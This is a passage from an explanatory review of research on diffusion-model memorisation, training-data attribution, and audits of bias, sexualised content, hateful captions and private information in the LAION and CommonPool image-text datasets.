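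In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions or looking at the training data. The pictures included stock photographs, brand watermarks and two template rooms into which online art shops insert different artworks. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* had already traced both rooms to duplicated LAION pictures. Captions for such product pictures describe the artwork rather than the room, so the model had memorised a scene that the text hardly mentions.

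These cases remain rare. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that memorisation does not appear when developers train models in the usual way on large datasets. It suggests this is because the training time needed for memorisation grows in proportion to dataset size and soon becomes impractical. Heavily duplicated pictures could be an exception because the model trains on them more often.

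### The same face from different photographs

Some generated pictures do not depend on any particular photograph. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) divided a collection of celebrity portraits into two sets with no pictures in common. They trained one model on each set and had both models generate a face from the same starting noise.

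| Portraits per model | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each model produced near-copies of its own training pictures |
| 1,000 | The faces resembled training pictures but had distortions |
| 100,000 | The two models produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled their training pictures |

Two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 portraits made almost the same face, so that face could not have depended on any one photograph. It depended on what the two sets had in common. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that two models trained on separate sets of only 2,048 portraits also produced nearly identical faces at first, until longer training led to memorisation.

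*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the experiment with another type of diffusion model and found the same agreement at high noise levels. When the two models started from a picture with very little noise, they produced different images. Fine details may therefore depend on which photographs a model trained on.

Cropped portraits are much more alike than the pictures associated with the word "archive". For a subject with only a few dozen photographs, two separate sets might have too little in common for the models trained on them to produce similar images, and individual photographs could have more influence on the output.

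### Pictures as mosaics of patches

A perfectly fitted model would only copy its training pictures, so a model can make new pictures only if something limits what it learns. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) works out the consequences of two such limits in small convolutional networks. First, the network estimates each pixel from only a small patch around it. Second, it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch appears in the picture.

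Under these limits, the best estimate for a pixel is a weighted average of the central pixels of all training patches:

estimate = Σ wₚ × centre(p), with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖q − αₜp‖² / 2σₜ²).

Here q is the noisy patch around the pixel, p is a patch from any training picture, and αₜ and σₜ describe the noise level as before. Patches that resemble q get the most weight. As the noise falls, one patch gets most of the weight, but distant parts of the generated picture can end up matching patches from different photographs.

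In the simplest example, the training set has one black picture and one white one. A model without these limits would produce only those two. A model that uses patches of three by three pixels can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formulas with trained networks that started from the same noise. For each of four collections of small pictures, the best match had a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would mean the formulas predicted every pixel exactly. The theory also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

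The platform photograph might contribute part of a coat or the edge of a suitcase to such a mosaic, but similar patches could also come from the luggage advertisement.

The theory fits large generators less well. Stable Diffusion uses captions and works on compressed pictures, and its attention layers combine information from distant areas. For a small network with attention, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention forms coherent objects out of the mosaic. A later revision of *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) also argues that the two limits do not fully describe trained models, especially ones with attention. The cause of the first limit is disputed too. According to *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues trace it mainly to correlations in the training pictures rather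 than the network's design.

### How attribution methods work

Data attribution is the attempt to find the training pictures that most influenced a particular output. Retraining a large generator without each candidate picture would take far too long, so researchers use approximations. One approach compares how training on the generated picture and on each training picture would change the model's parameters. Another alters the model so that it can no longer reproduce the generated picture well, then checks which training pictures it also reproduces less well.

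Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, started from a method of the second kind. It changes the model's internal numbers from θ to

θ′ = θ + (a/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ, θ).

L(ẑ, θ) is the model's error on the generated picture ẑ, and ∇L is the direction that increases this error fastest. N is the number of training pictures and a sets the size of the step. F⁻¹ keeps the change from damaging the rest of what the model has learned. Each training picture z then gets the score

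τ(z) = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ).

A high score means that the model became worse at reconstructing the training image z after unlearning the generated image. Training images with high scores are assumed to have been important in producing the generated one.

Scoring 100,000 training pictures this way takes more than two hours per generated picture. Wang and colleagues therefore used these scores to train a faster model, which places the embeddings of influential training pictures close to the embedding of the generated picture. Searching these embeddings takes about 19 milliseconds.

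The researchers tested the methods on a generator trained on 100,000 pictures from MS-COCO. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the training pictures that a method ranked highest, retrained the generator from scratch and measured how much its error on the generated picture rose. The table gives the average increase, multiplied by 1,000.

| How they chose the pictures to remove | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
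|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Similar text, using CLIP | 3.82 | 4.19 | 5.52 |
| Similar pictures, using CLIP | 4.18 | 4.69 | 6.44 |
| Fast attribution | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |
| Slow attribution | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 |

A CLIP search like the one on LAION's search page found some influential pictures but missed many that attribution identified. Searching by text alone did only slightly better than chance when 500 pictures were removed. These findings are direct evidence against treating search results as a list of sources.

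Even the smallest test removed 500 pictures, or 0.5% of the training data. The result is evidence that those pictures mattered as a group, but it doesn't show what would have happened if only one of them had been removed.

The evidence for Stable Diffusion is weaker because Wang and colleagues could not afford to retrain it and checked only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one. The candidate pictures came from LAION-400M, although Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. The fast method also ranks pictures by influence without estimating how large that influence is, so the top result could be a decisive source or just the first of thousands of pictures that each had almost no effect.

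*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on Kamb and Ganguli's theory. It compares patches of the generated picture with patches of training pictures, so it can point to an area of a photograph without access to the model. Work on methods that need less computation continued with *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026).

### Removing one source at a time

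Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, found a way to test the effect of removing a single training picture without retraining. They trained groups of 22 or 24 small diffusion models, each on a different selection of about half the training pictures, and averaged the models' noise estimates to generate a picture. To remove a training picture's influence, they dropped every model that had trained on it. They arranged the selections so that at least one remaining model had trained on each of the other pictures.

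With small training sets, the most influential picture usually looked like the generated one, but this connection weakened as the sets grew. For a group of models trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford found training pictures very close to the generated digits, but removing those pictures made no perceptible difference to the output.

They measured how far a generated picture y can be attributed to one source by its "counterfactual radius",

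r(y) = max ‖y − y₋ₛ‖,

where y₋ₛ is the picture generated without source s and the maximum covers all sources. If r is zero, the picture stays exactly the same whichever source is missing. This happened with 14 of 3,731 generated digits in a test that used only black and white pixels and divided the training pictures into 190 sources.

The average radius fell as the training sets grew. Dai and Gifford extended this trend to 100 million pictures and predicted that removing any one source would make an imperceptible difference. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest set had 162,770 pictures and their models used no captions. The prediction also would not apply to a photograph that the model had memorised.

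A generated picture still depends on the training data even when it cannot be attributed to one source. If 1,000 photographs contain much the same information about railway platforms, removing any one may change nothing, but removing all of them could leave the generator unable to draw a platform. Dai and Gifford did not test combinations of sources.

### Influence across 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues measured influence across whole groups of pictures. Software marked about 277 million people in LAION-400M. The researchers dropped areas too small to judge, which left 199,931,986 marked people in 107,545,236 pictures. In a check of 200 pictures, the marks were fully correct in 82.5%.

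To train a classifier for perceived gender, the researchers had three vision-language models label a sample of 3 million marked people and used mainly the cases where all three agreed. The classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on held-out examples. A second classifier, which sorts people into seven groups by perceived race or ethnicity, reached 87.4%. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.638, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, only slightly below the annotators' agreement with each other, 0.654. The labels record how people look to others, not how they identify themselves, and the only gender categories are men, women, and unclear or mixed cases.

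About 42% of the marked people appeared to be men and 35% women. About 28% were labeled white, the largest of the seven racial or ethnic groups, though more than half had no clear label for race or ethnicity.

The researchers then selected captions with any of 63 crime-related words and calculated how much each group's share differed from its share in the whole dataset:

change = (share among pictures with crime words / share overall) − 1.

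| Perceived group | Change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in images with crime words in their captions as in the dataset overall. A sentiment program rated 40% of the non-neutral captions for images of people who looked Middle Eastern as negative, the highest share of any ethnic group. The figure was 33% for men and 21% for women.

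The same crime word might accompany a picture of a suspect, a victim, a lawyer or an actor in a television drama, so a model trained on the pair cannot learn the person's part in the crime from that word alone.

### From the dataset to the model

To test whether such patterns carry over to models, Girrbach and colleagues used words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from prompts like "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and calculated the same share.

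They fitted a straight line that predicts the generated share from the dataset share. The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(m − m̂)² / Σ(m − m̄)²,

where m is the generated share of women for a word, m̂ is the line's prediction and m̄ is the average over all words. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP, they measured how much closer each word's embedding was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. There R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the pictures they used. They summarise these results as a linear fit predicting 60–70% of gender bias. Results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

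An R² of 0.64 means that the line accounts for 64% of the variation between words. It does not mean that the dataset produced 64% of the women in the generated pictures, and it cannot connect any of them to a particular photograph. Suppose 600 of 1,000 relevant pictures for "traveller" show women, and the platform photograph is one of the 600. Removing it would lower the share from 60% to 59.96% and hardly change the line's prediction.

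The fit is also a correlation. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to resemble LAION-400M. The models' CLIP text encoder may also have brought in similar associations from OpenAI's data. A stronger test would be to retrain the model after changing the balance of men and women in the training pictures.

### Captions, prompts and frequency

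A good linear fit does not show whether a generator repeats a bias or amplifies it, because the generated shares could follow a straight line and still be more extreme than those in the dataset. Comparing the shares directly is also problematic because captions and prompts are worded differently.

Suppose 1,000 captions contain "engineer". Of these, 200 specify a woman, and their pictures show women. The other 800 don't mention gender, and 100 of their pictures show women. Women make up 30% of the whole set but only 12.5% of the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt "A picture of an engineer". A generator that produces 12.5% women seems to amplify the bias, although it matches the pictures with the most comparable captions. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) attribute much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of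 gender bias in occupations to such differences between captions and prompts.

How well a model handles a concept also depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that steady improvements required exponentially more examples. This finding, too, relates a concept to many pictures, so it cannot identify the source of one output.

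A generator may not reproduce something even if it appears often in the training data. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used 32,000 automatically identified visual features to compare real pictures with ones that four generators made from the same captions. Bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents were much rarer in the generated pictures, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were much more common.

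## What have audits found about how people are labelled?

Girrbach and colleagues' count of crime words is a dataset audit, a systematic study of what a dataset contains. Few auditors can label 200 million people, so most have relied on methods that need fewer resources, each of which misses something.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Types words into a search index and looks at the top results | How typical the results are, and any word the auditor did not think of |
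| Random sample | Draws pairs at random and checks them by eye | Rare material |
| Classifier | Runs software over millions of captions or pictures | Whatever the software misjudges |
| Model test | Shows pictures to a trained model and offers it a list of labels | Whether the training data caused the answers |

Random samples have to be large to catch rare material. If 0.3% of captions are hateful, a sample of 500 has a 22% chance of containing none. Looking at the worst material is also hard on people. In the 2021 audit of LAION-400M, the three researchers reported nausea and headaches, and worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the pictures.

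Software can check far more than a person can. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), for example, searched the writing inside pictures as well as the captions. But someone has to decide what the software should look for. Model tests have the same weakness. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) points out that any developer can invent a label and the model will return some result for it.

### Ordinary words and sexualised pictures

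In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into LAION-400M's search page for their paper *Multimodal datasets* (2021). Searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman" returned pictures from pornographic websites. Family words such as "aunty", "mummy" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) gave similar results, as did "big" and "small". Some of the pictures showed sexual violence, and others were faked images of female celebrities.

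The search page ran on CLIP embeddings, so CLIP's own associations might have produced these results. To check, Birhane and colleagues counted captions directly. They took every image-text pair whose caption contained "desi" (a word for people from South Asia), "nun" or "Latina", then searched the caption and the image's web address for any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

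| Word | Captions with the word | Pairs with a listed term | Of these, tagged as unsafe by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

The figures in the last two columns differ widely. LAION's tag, which came from CLIP, probably missed many explicit pictures, and the list of terms probably caught harmless ones. The platform photograph's alt text ends in "photo", which contains the letters "hot". The paper does not say whether the search matched only whole words, and web addresses have no spaces to separate words. It gives no rate for an ordinary word such as "table", so readers can't tell how much of the 34% is background. The list could also have missed explicit pictures with bland captions and addresses.

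### How a few sites can take over a word

LAION had announced that less than 1% of LAION-400M was unsafe for work. That estimate could be correct even if a third of the pairs for one word were pornographic. By Bayes' rule, the share of a word's pairs that come from one kind of site is

p(site | word) = p(word | site) × p(site) / p(word).

In a hypothetical dataset of 1 million image-text pairs, 1% come from pornographic sites. If one in 100 captions from those sites contains "nun", they contribute 100 pairs with that word. If one in 10,000 captions from other sites contains it, the remaining 990,000 pairs contribute 99. Pornographic sites then supply about half of the pictures for "nun", despite supplying only 1% of the dataset.

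Pornographic sites, like online shops, can use alt text to attract visitors from search engines. Birhane and colleagues report that "mom", "sister", "daughter" and "nun" are frequent in the captions of explicit pictures. A convent may publish a dozen photographs without alt text, and none of them can enter the dataset. The word "nun" is neutral on both kinds of site, but the sites that use it most often in alt text have the most influence on what a model learns from it.

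Birhane and colleagues go further and state that most web pictures with usable alt text are pornographic. They give no count, but their argument doesn't rely on one, since the effect depends on a site's share of the pictures captioned with a given word, rather than its share of the web. They also found the reverse problem, in which some innocent pictures, including ones of schoolgirls, had captions full of terms that sexual predators search for.

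Models trained on such data can learn the association. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP models and found evidence of sexual objectification of women and girls.

### When the wrong caption scores higher

LAION-400M includes only image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tested this cut-off on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption that called the picture a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one that called Collins a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag scored 0.31. The filter would have kept only the wrong caption.

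The result was similar for Barack Obama's 2012 official portrait. A caption describing a former president of the United States scored below 0.3, while one repeating the false claim that Obama was an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

Birhane and colleagues attribute the astronaut result to gender bias in CLIP, but the captions' wording could also explain it. "Smiling" and "orange jumpsuit" correctly describe the image, and the caption with "astronaut" includes neither detail. A cleaner test would change only that one word. The Obama captions also differ in length and content. The examples show that the filter can prefer a false caption, but not how often it does, because the researchers wrote all four captions themselves to show how easily such cases arise.

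### Measuring hateful captions

In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues used a classifier instead of search words to test whether a larger dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, the 2.32 billion English pairs of LAION-5B. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files across the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B.

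A language toolkit called pysentimiento gave every caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. "Targeted" means that the text is about a specific person or group. The researchers defined the Hate Content Rate as the percentage of captions whose score exceeds a threshold P:

HCR(P) = 100 × (captions with a score above P) / (captions checked).

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% of captions for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B, an increase of 15%. The paper's headline figure of nearly 12% is more cautious because it compares the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset, 0.304%, with the lower end for the larger one, 0.341%. Across all of LAION-2B, 0.344% would be about 8 million captions.

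The samples are so large that chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, and the rate was higher in LAION-2B for all three kinds of speech. The cause is less clear. Birhane and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that LAION had lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two datasets. They also suspect that LAION had drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl to reach its target size. In either case, the rate would have risen because of how LAION expanded the dataset, rather than because of size itself. LAION stored the score of every pair, so a researcher could test the first explanation by recalculating the rate for LAION-2B pairs that score at least 0.3.

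### Can the classifier be trusted?

Hateful captions are so rare that small errors matter. If h is the true share of hateful captions, s the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless captions that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

HCR = s × h + f × (1 − h).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the classifier catches 80% of hateful captions and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others, which would be a very good error rate for such software. The true rate of hateful captions would then be about 0.12% in the first dataset and 0.18% in the second, and most of the flagged captions would be harmless. The increase would be 47%, larger than the measured one. The increase could be spurious only if the classifier made more errors on the second dataset, for instance because its captions came from different kinds of websites.

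In one of the paper's examples, the classifier gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. Some readers would call the headline hateful and others partisan. The caption might also come from a page that criticised the claim, but the text alone doesn't show whether it did, so the loss of context makes audits harder as well as training.

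Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no research on how the toolkit performs on different varieties of English. They cite earlier work that found hate-speech classifiers flag tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. They ask other researchers to repeat the audit with different software.

### Why filtering only the pictures leaves hateful text

LAION estimated the probability that each image-text pair contained unsafe content, using only the image, and suggested removing pairs at 0.5 or above. Birhane and colleagues compared these estimates with scores for the text in LAION-2B.

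| LAION's estimate for the picture | Captions with a hatefulness score above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Unsafe (0.5 or above) | 6.25% |
| Safe (below 0.5) | 0.24% |

Hateful text was much more common with unsafe pictures, but there are far more safe pictures. Combined with the overall rate of 0.344%, these shares imply that roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions would remain after the filter. The picture and text scores were only weakly correlated (0.227, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In a reading of some of the remaining captions, the researchers found threats of sexual violence against women next to inoffensive pictures.

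A later audit of a different dataset had a similar result. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) checked the data used to pretrain LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Software flagged 7,111 pictures and 892 captions, but it flagged both the picture and the caption in only 472 pairs. A filter that checked only pictures would have missed the other 420 flagged captions.

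### Faces, crime and the size of the dataset

The rate of hateful captions in a dataset does not show what a model trained on it learns, so Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 public CLIP-type models, some trained on LAION-400M and some on LAION-2B. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt, has a neutral expression, consented to the photograph and chose their own race and gender from a short list.

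For each face, a model had to choose among eight labels in the form "a photo of a ...": "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The researchers calculated the cosine similarity c between the face and each label and turned the results into probabilities:

p(label j) = exp(100cⱼ) / Σ exp(100cₖ).

The factor of 100 turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If "criminal" scores 0.25, "human being" scores 0.23 and the other labels score much lower, "criminal" gets a probability of 88%. The table gives the percentage of men whose most probable label was "criminal" in a large model (ViT-L-14, with 428 million parameters) and a small one (ViT-B-32, with 151 million).

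| Men | Large model, LAION-400M | Large model, LAION-2B | Small model, LAION-400M | Small model, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% | 77% | 99% | 80% |
| Latino | 2% | 71% | 98% | 51% |
| White | 8% | 61% | 89% | 33% |
| Asian | 0% | 29% | 89% | 10% |

The paper's summary gives the increase for Black men as 65%, but it is 65 percentage points, or about six times the original rate. More data had the opposite effect on the small model and on another small design, for which the rate for Black men fell from 89% to 49%. An earlier version of the work, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), concentrated on one large model, whose average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The later results do not support a general rule that more data makes models more likely to label people as criminals. The order of the groups was more consistent. After training on LAION-2B,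 all the designs compared labelled Black men as criminals most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian men.

The large model's increase also looks different once the other labels are included. For Black men, "criminal" rose by about as much as "suspicious person" fell, and "human being" hardly changed, so the model had mostly swapped one insulting label for another. "Human being" rose by 50 points for Asian men but fell by 56 points for white women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women.

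### How much depends on the labels

Birhane and colleagues admit that other labels, prompts or model designs could easily reverse their results, and that differences in batch size and training length probably affected them. But they say they made the most standard choices available, copied the procedure from public example code and still could not avoid the bias.

The 2024 test took seven of its eight labels from a test by OpenAI. The eighth, "human being", replaced OpenAI's 14 labels for race and gender, which were terms like "Black man". Few people would write "human being" under a portrait, and if the phrase is rare in captions, a model may score "criminal" higher for that reason alone. This could explain why so many faces of every group got an insulting label, but not why Black and Latino men got one more often than white men in the same T-shirt.

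*Evaluating CLIP* found that OpenAI's original model gave a non-human label to 14.4% of pictures of Black people, and to less than 8% of pictures of every other group. The models in the 2024 study almost never did so. Neither did the models that the makers of CommonPool tested for *DataComp* (2023), where the probability of a non-human label was at most 0.1% in any group. But a good result on one kind of mislabelling is weak evidence about others. The *DataComp* models, which had trained on pictures with blurred faces, classified 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men as women.

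### Identity words

Words that people use to describe themselves also appear with sexual content. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) used software to sort LAION-400M captions by topic, and found that many of the most common topics for captions with words for sexual identities were sexual. For "heterosexuality", the most common topic was "LGBT Porn", which they take as a sign that the word refers to a type of pornographic video. The result could also be a mistake by the topic software.

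Díaz and colleagues warn that deleting the sexual pairs might remove nearly half of all captions that contain certain identity words. A generator trained on the rest would have fewer examples of these groups overall. They suggest adding other pictures to restore the balance, or keeping the pairs and tagging them as sexual so that a model can learn to recognise such content without producing it. They present the analysis as a demonstration of their method and do not measure the software's errors or train a model on the filtered data.

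In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP with 374 words in ten categories of bias. They then searched a large dataset used to train CLIP models for some of the stereotypes they had found, and saw the same associations. For part of this work they inferred gender from pronouns in the captions, which left out the many captions without pronouns.

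### Does the dataset mirror the web or distort it?

A defender of LAION could argue that the dataset only reflects what people publish, and some evidence fits this view. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) examined whether 43 CLIP models reproduce the snap judgements people make from faces, such as how trustworthy someone looks. The larger a model's training set, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. The study also found such biases in Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP to read prompts.

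Hong and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues found that filters like the ones LAION used keep data about some groups more often than data about others, so the dataset is not a random sample of the web. The prejudice may begin on the web, but how much of it ends up in the dataset depends on LAION's decisions.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) compares the English and multilingual parts of the dataset, using software to detect faces and estimate age, gender, race and emotion. It found very similar mixtures of people in the two parts, though one might expect the mixture to vary with the language of the captions. The similarity could mean that the web shows much the same mixture of people across languages, that both CLIP filters favored the same kinds of picture, or that the face software makes the same mistakes in both parts. Comparing the dataset with unfiltered pages would help distinguish these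 explanations, but LAION did not keep its raw data.

The study also looks for links between emotion and groups such as women or older people. The loss of context limits what an audit can find here, because the software classifies emotion only from facial expressions. It would treat an actor's tears in a television still the same as the tears of the woman on the platform.

Some developers now provide labels for auditors to use. *MONET* (2026), a new open dataset for training image generators, includes estimates of how many men, women and people of different ages appear in each picture, along with their skin tone and cultural origin. Its makers call these estimates coarse and intend them only for statistics about the whole dataset. Auditors who use them don't have to label the pictures themselves, but their audits inherit the errors of the model that produced the estimates.

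## How did private photographs get into the datasets, and what was done?

LAION's software collected links to pictures from archived web pages without checking who had posted each picture or whom they expected to see it.

Families post birthday pictures on blogs for their relatives, newspapers print snapshots supplied by the people they interview, and confidential files leak. Other websites may copy any of these pictures, so a photograph can reach a dataset from a site its subject has never heard of. CommonPool's makers assumed that people had meant to share whatever was openly available online, but accepted that some websites might have published confidential material.

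### Contextual integrity

That assumption conflicts with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret. Nissenbaum describes each flow by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it moves. A change in any of them can break the norms, even if the information stays the same.

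The table applies the five features to a medical photograph.

| Feature | In a patient's file | In an image-text dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Person it is about | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The doctor | Software that collects links from archived pages |
| Recipient | Other people treating the patient | Anyone who downloads the dataset |
| Kind of information | A picture of a medical condition | The same picture, with its alt text |
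| Terms | Confidential, for treatment | None that the patient agreed to |

In 2022, an artist found photographs from her own medical records in LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes the records as leaked, so medical confidentiality had probably been breached before LAION's software found the photographs. Everyone who downloaded the dataset then received their URLs. In response to a removal request, one of LAION-5B's authors said that the website with the pictures was responsible, because LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images".

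The reply has some merit, because deleting LAION's link would leave the picture online, while removing the picture from the website would stop new downloads from that address. But a patient may not know who runs the website or how the picture got there, and LAION could have deleted its link as well.

In 2024, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures, including family photographs, that might reveal private information about children. None of the pictures was illegal. LAION (2024) reported that only some of them contained private information, but it removed every link that matched the list. The 399 links are only the ones Human Rights Watch reported, so they can't be used to estimate how many such pictures the dataset contains.

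LAION did not explain how it decided which pictures were private. If it looked for sensitive details, such as a home address, its standard may have differed from Nissenbaum's. A picture of a child blowing out candles contains nothing sensitive, but parents who posted it for relatives may still object to its use in training an image generator.

Legal scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when information about them is public but scattered or hard to find. People whose photos appear on a blog with 12 readers have some of this protection, but they lose it when those photos are added to a searchable collection of billions of pictures.

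Contextual integrity does not settle every case, because people can disagree about a setting's norms. The woman on the railway platform might accept a newspaper printing her photograph and a historian later using it. People could still disagree about whether the norms of news photography also allow a company to train an image generator on it.

### Personal information in CommonPool

Rachel Hong, who led the study of how CLIP filtering affects different groups, worked with legal scholars on the 2025 audit *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. In April of that year, the auditors downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They used text-recognition software to read text in the images, then used Presidio, a Microsoft program, to flag possible personal details in that text and in the captions.

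Presidio often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the auditors checked flagged pairs themselves and counted only those they could confirm. They also focused on English text. Both decisions make their counts more likely to be too low than too high.

Researchers found images in CommonPool of credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. The researchers traced one social security number to a military document posted on a social media account under the same name. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the picture from the dataset.

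The auditors confirmed 22 pairs whose captions linked a person's full name to their sexual orientation, 42 to their religion and 81 to their race or ethnicity. Many of these pairs came from news sites. In one case, a high-school student had given an interviewer a picture taken at a queer event. The student had probably agreed to appear in the article, but not in a training set. The auditors changed details in their published examples to protect the people in them, so readers cannot check these examples.

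The researchers looked more closely at résumés and cover letters. Their search found 3,634 still-downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible documents that did not look fake. They then looked for each applicant online and accepted a match only if at least three facts agreed, such as job title, city and university. This left 168 documents.

The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so 168 documents suggest about 168,000 in the whole dataset. For a count n of something this rare, chance variation is about √n, and the auditors' margin of error works out at roughly 2.5 times that:

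168 ± 2.5 × √168 ≈ 168 ± 32.

Multiplying by 1,000 gives their range of 136,000 to 200,000, which they consider an underestimate because many real people have no public profile to compare with a résumé.

Job applicants had often disclosed information about other people too, including the phone numbers of referees and the birth dates of their children. Some documents mentioned a disability or a criminal record. The most common sources were image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. Twenty of the 168 documents appeared more than once across such sites.

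The auditors also found children's passports and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, and a parent may have agreed to publication only there.

Some image files also recorded where the picture was taken. Cameras can write coordinates, times and names into a file without the owner noticing, and CommonPool's download program saves them. The auditors checked 5,000 files with location tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of those also contained a full name. Coordinates would help a researcher establish where the platform photograph was taken, but they could also reveal where a family lives.

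### What the face blurring missed

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring their faces. They used a program called SCRFD to locate each face, and the download program blurs those areas unless the user turns this off. The public table includes the face locations, so someone could also use them to extract the faces.

The auditors ran Amazon's face-detection software on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them, it found at least one face where SCRFD had found none. When the auditors looked at these pictures, 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 showed no face. At that rate, the number of pictures in the whole of CommonPool with missed human faces would be

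(854 / 100,000) × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million.

| Material | Confirmed by the auditors | Estimate for CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés and cover letters matched to a person online | 168 in 12.8 million pairs | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pairs from websites in certification programmes for US children's privacy law | 315 in 12.8 million pairs | 272,000 to 358,000 |
| Pictures of people in which SCRFD found no face | 854 in 100,000 pictures | 100 million to 119 million |

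The middle row counts pairs from these websites, whatever they show. Only 14 of the 315 showed a child's face.

Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, which may be too small for anyone to recognise the person. But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, 155 with a location, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. The estimate leaves out faces that Amazon's software also missed, and pictures where SCRFD had blurred some faces but not others.

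Blurring a face also does little to protect someone's identity if the caption names them. More thorough blurring might not make models much worse, since CommonPool's makers found that models trained with and without blurring performed about equally well.

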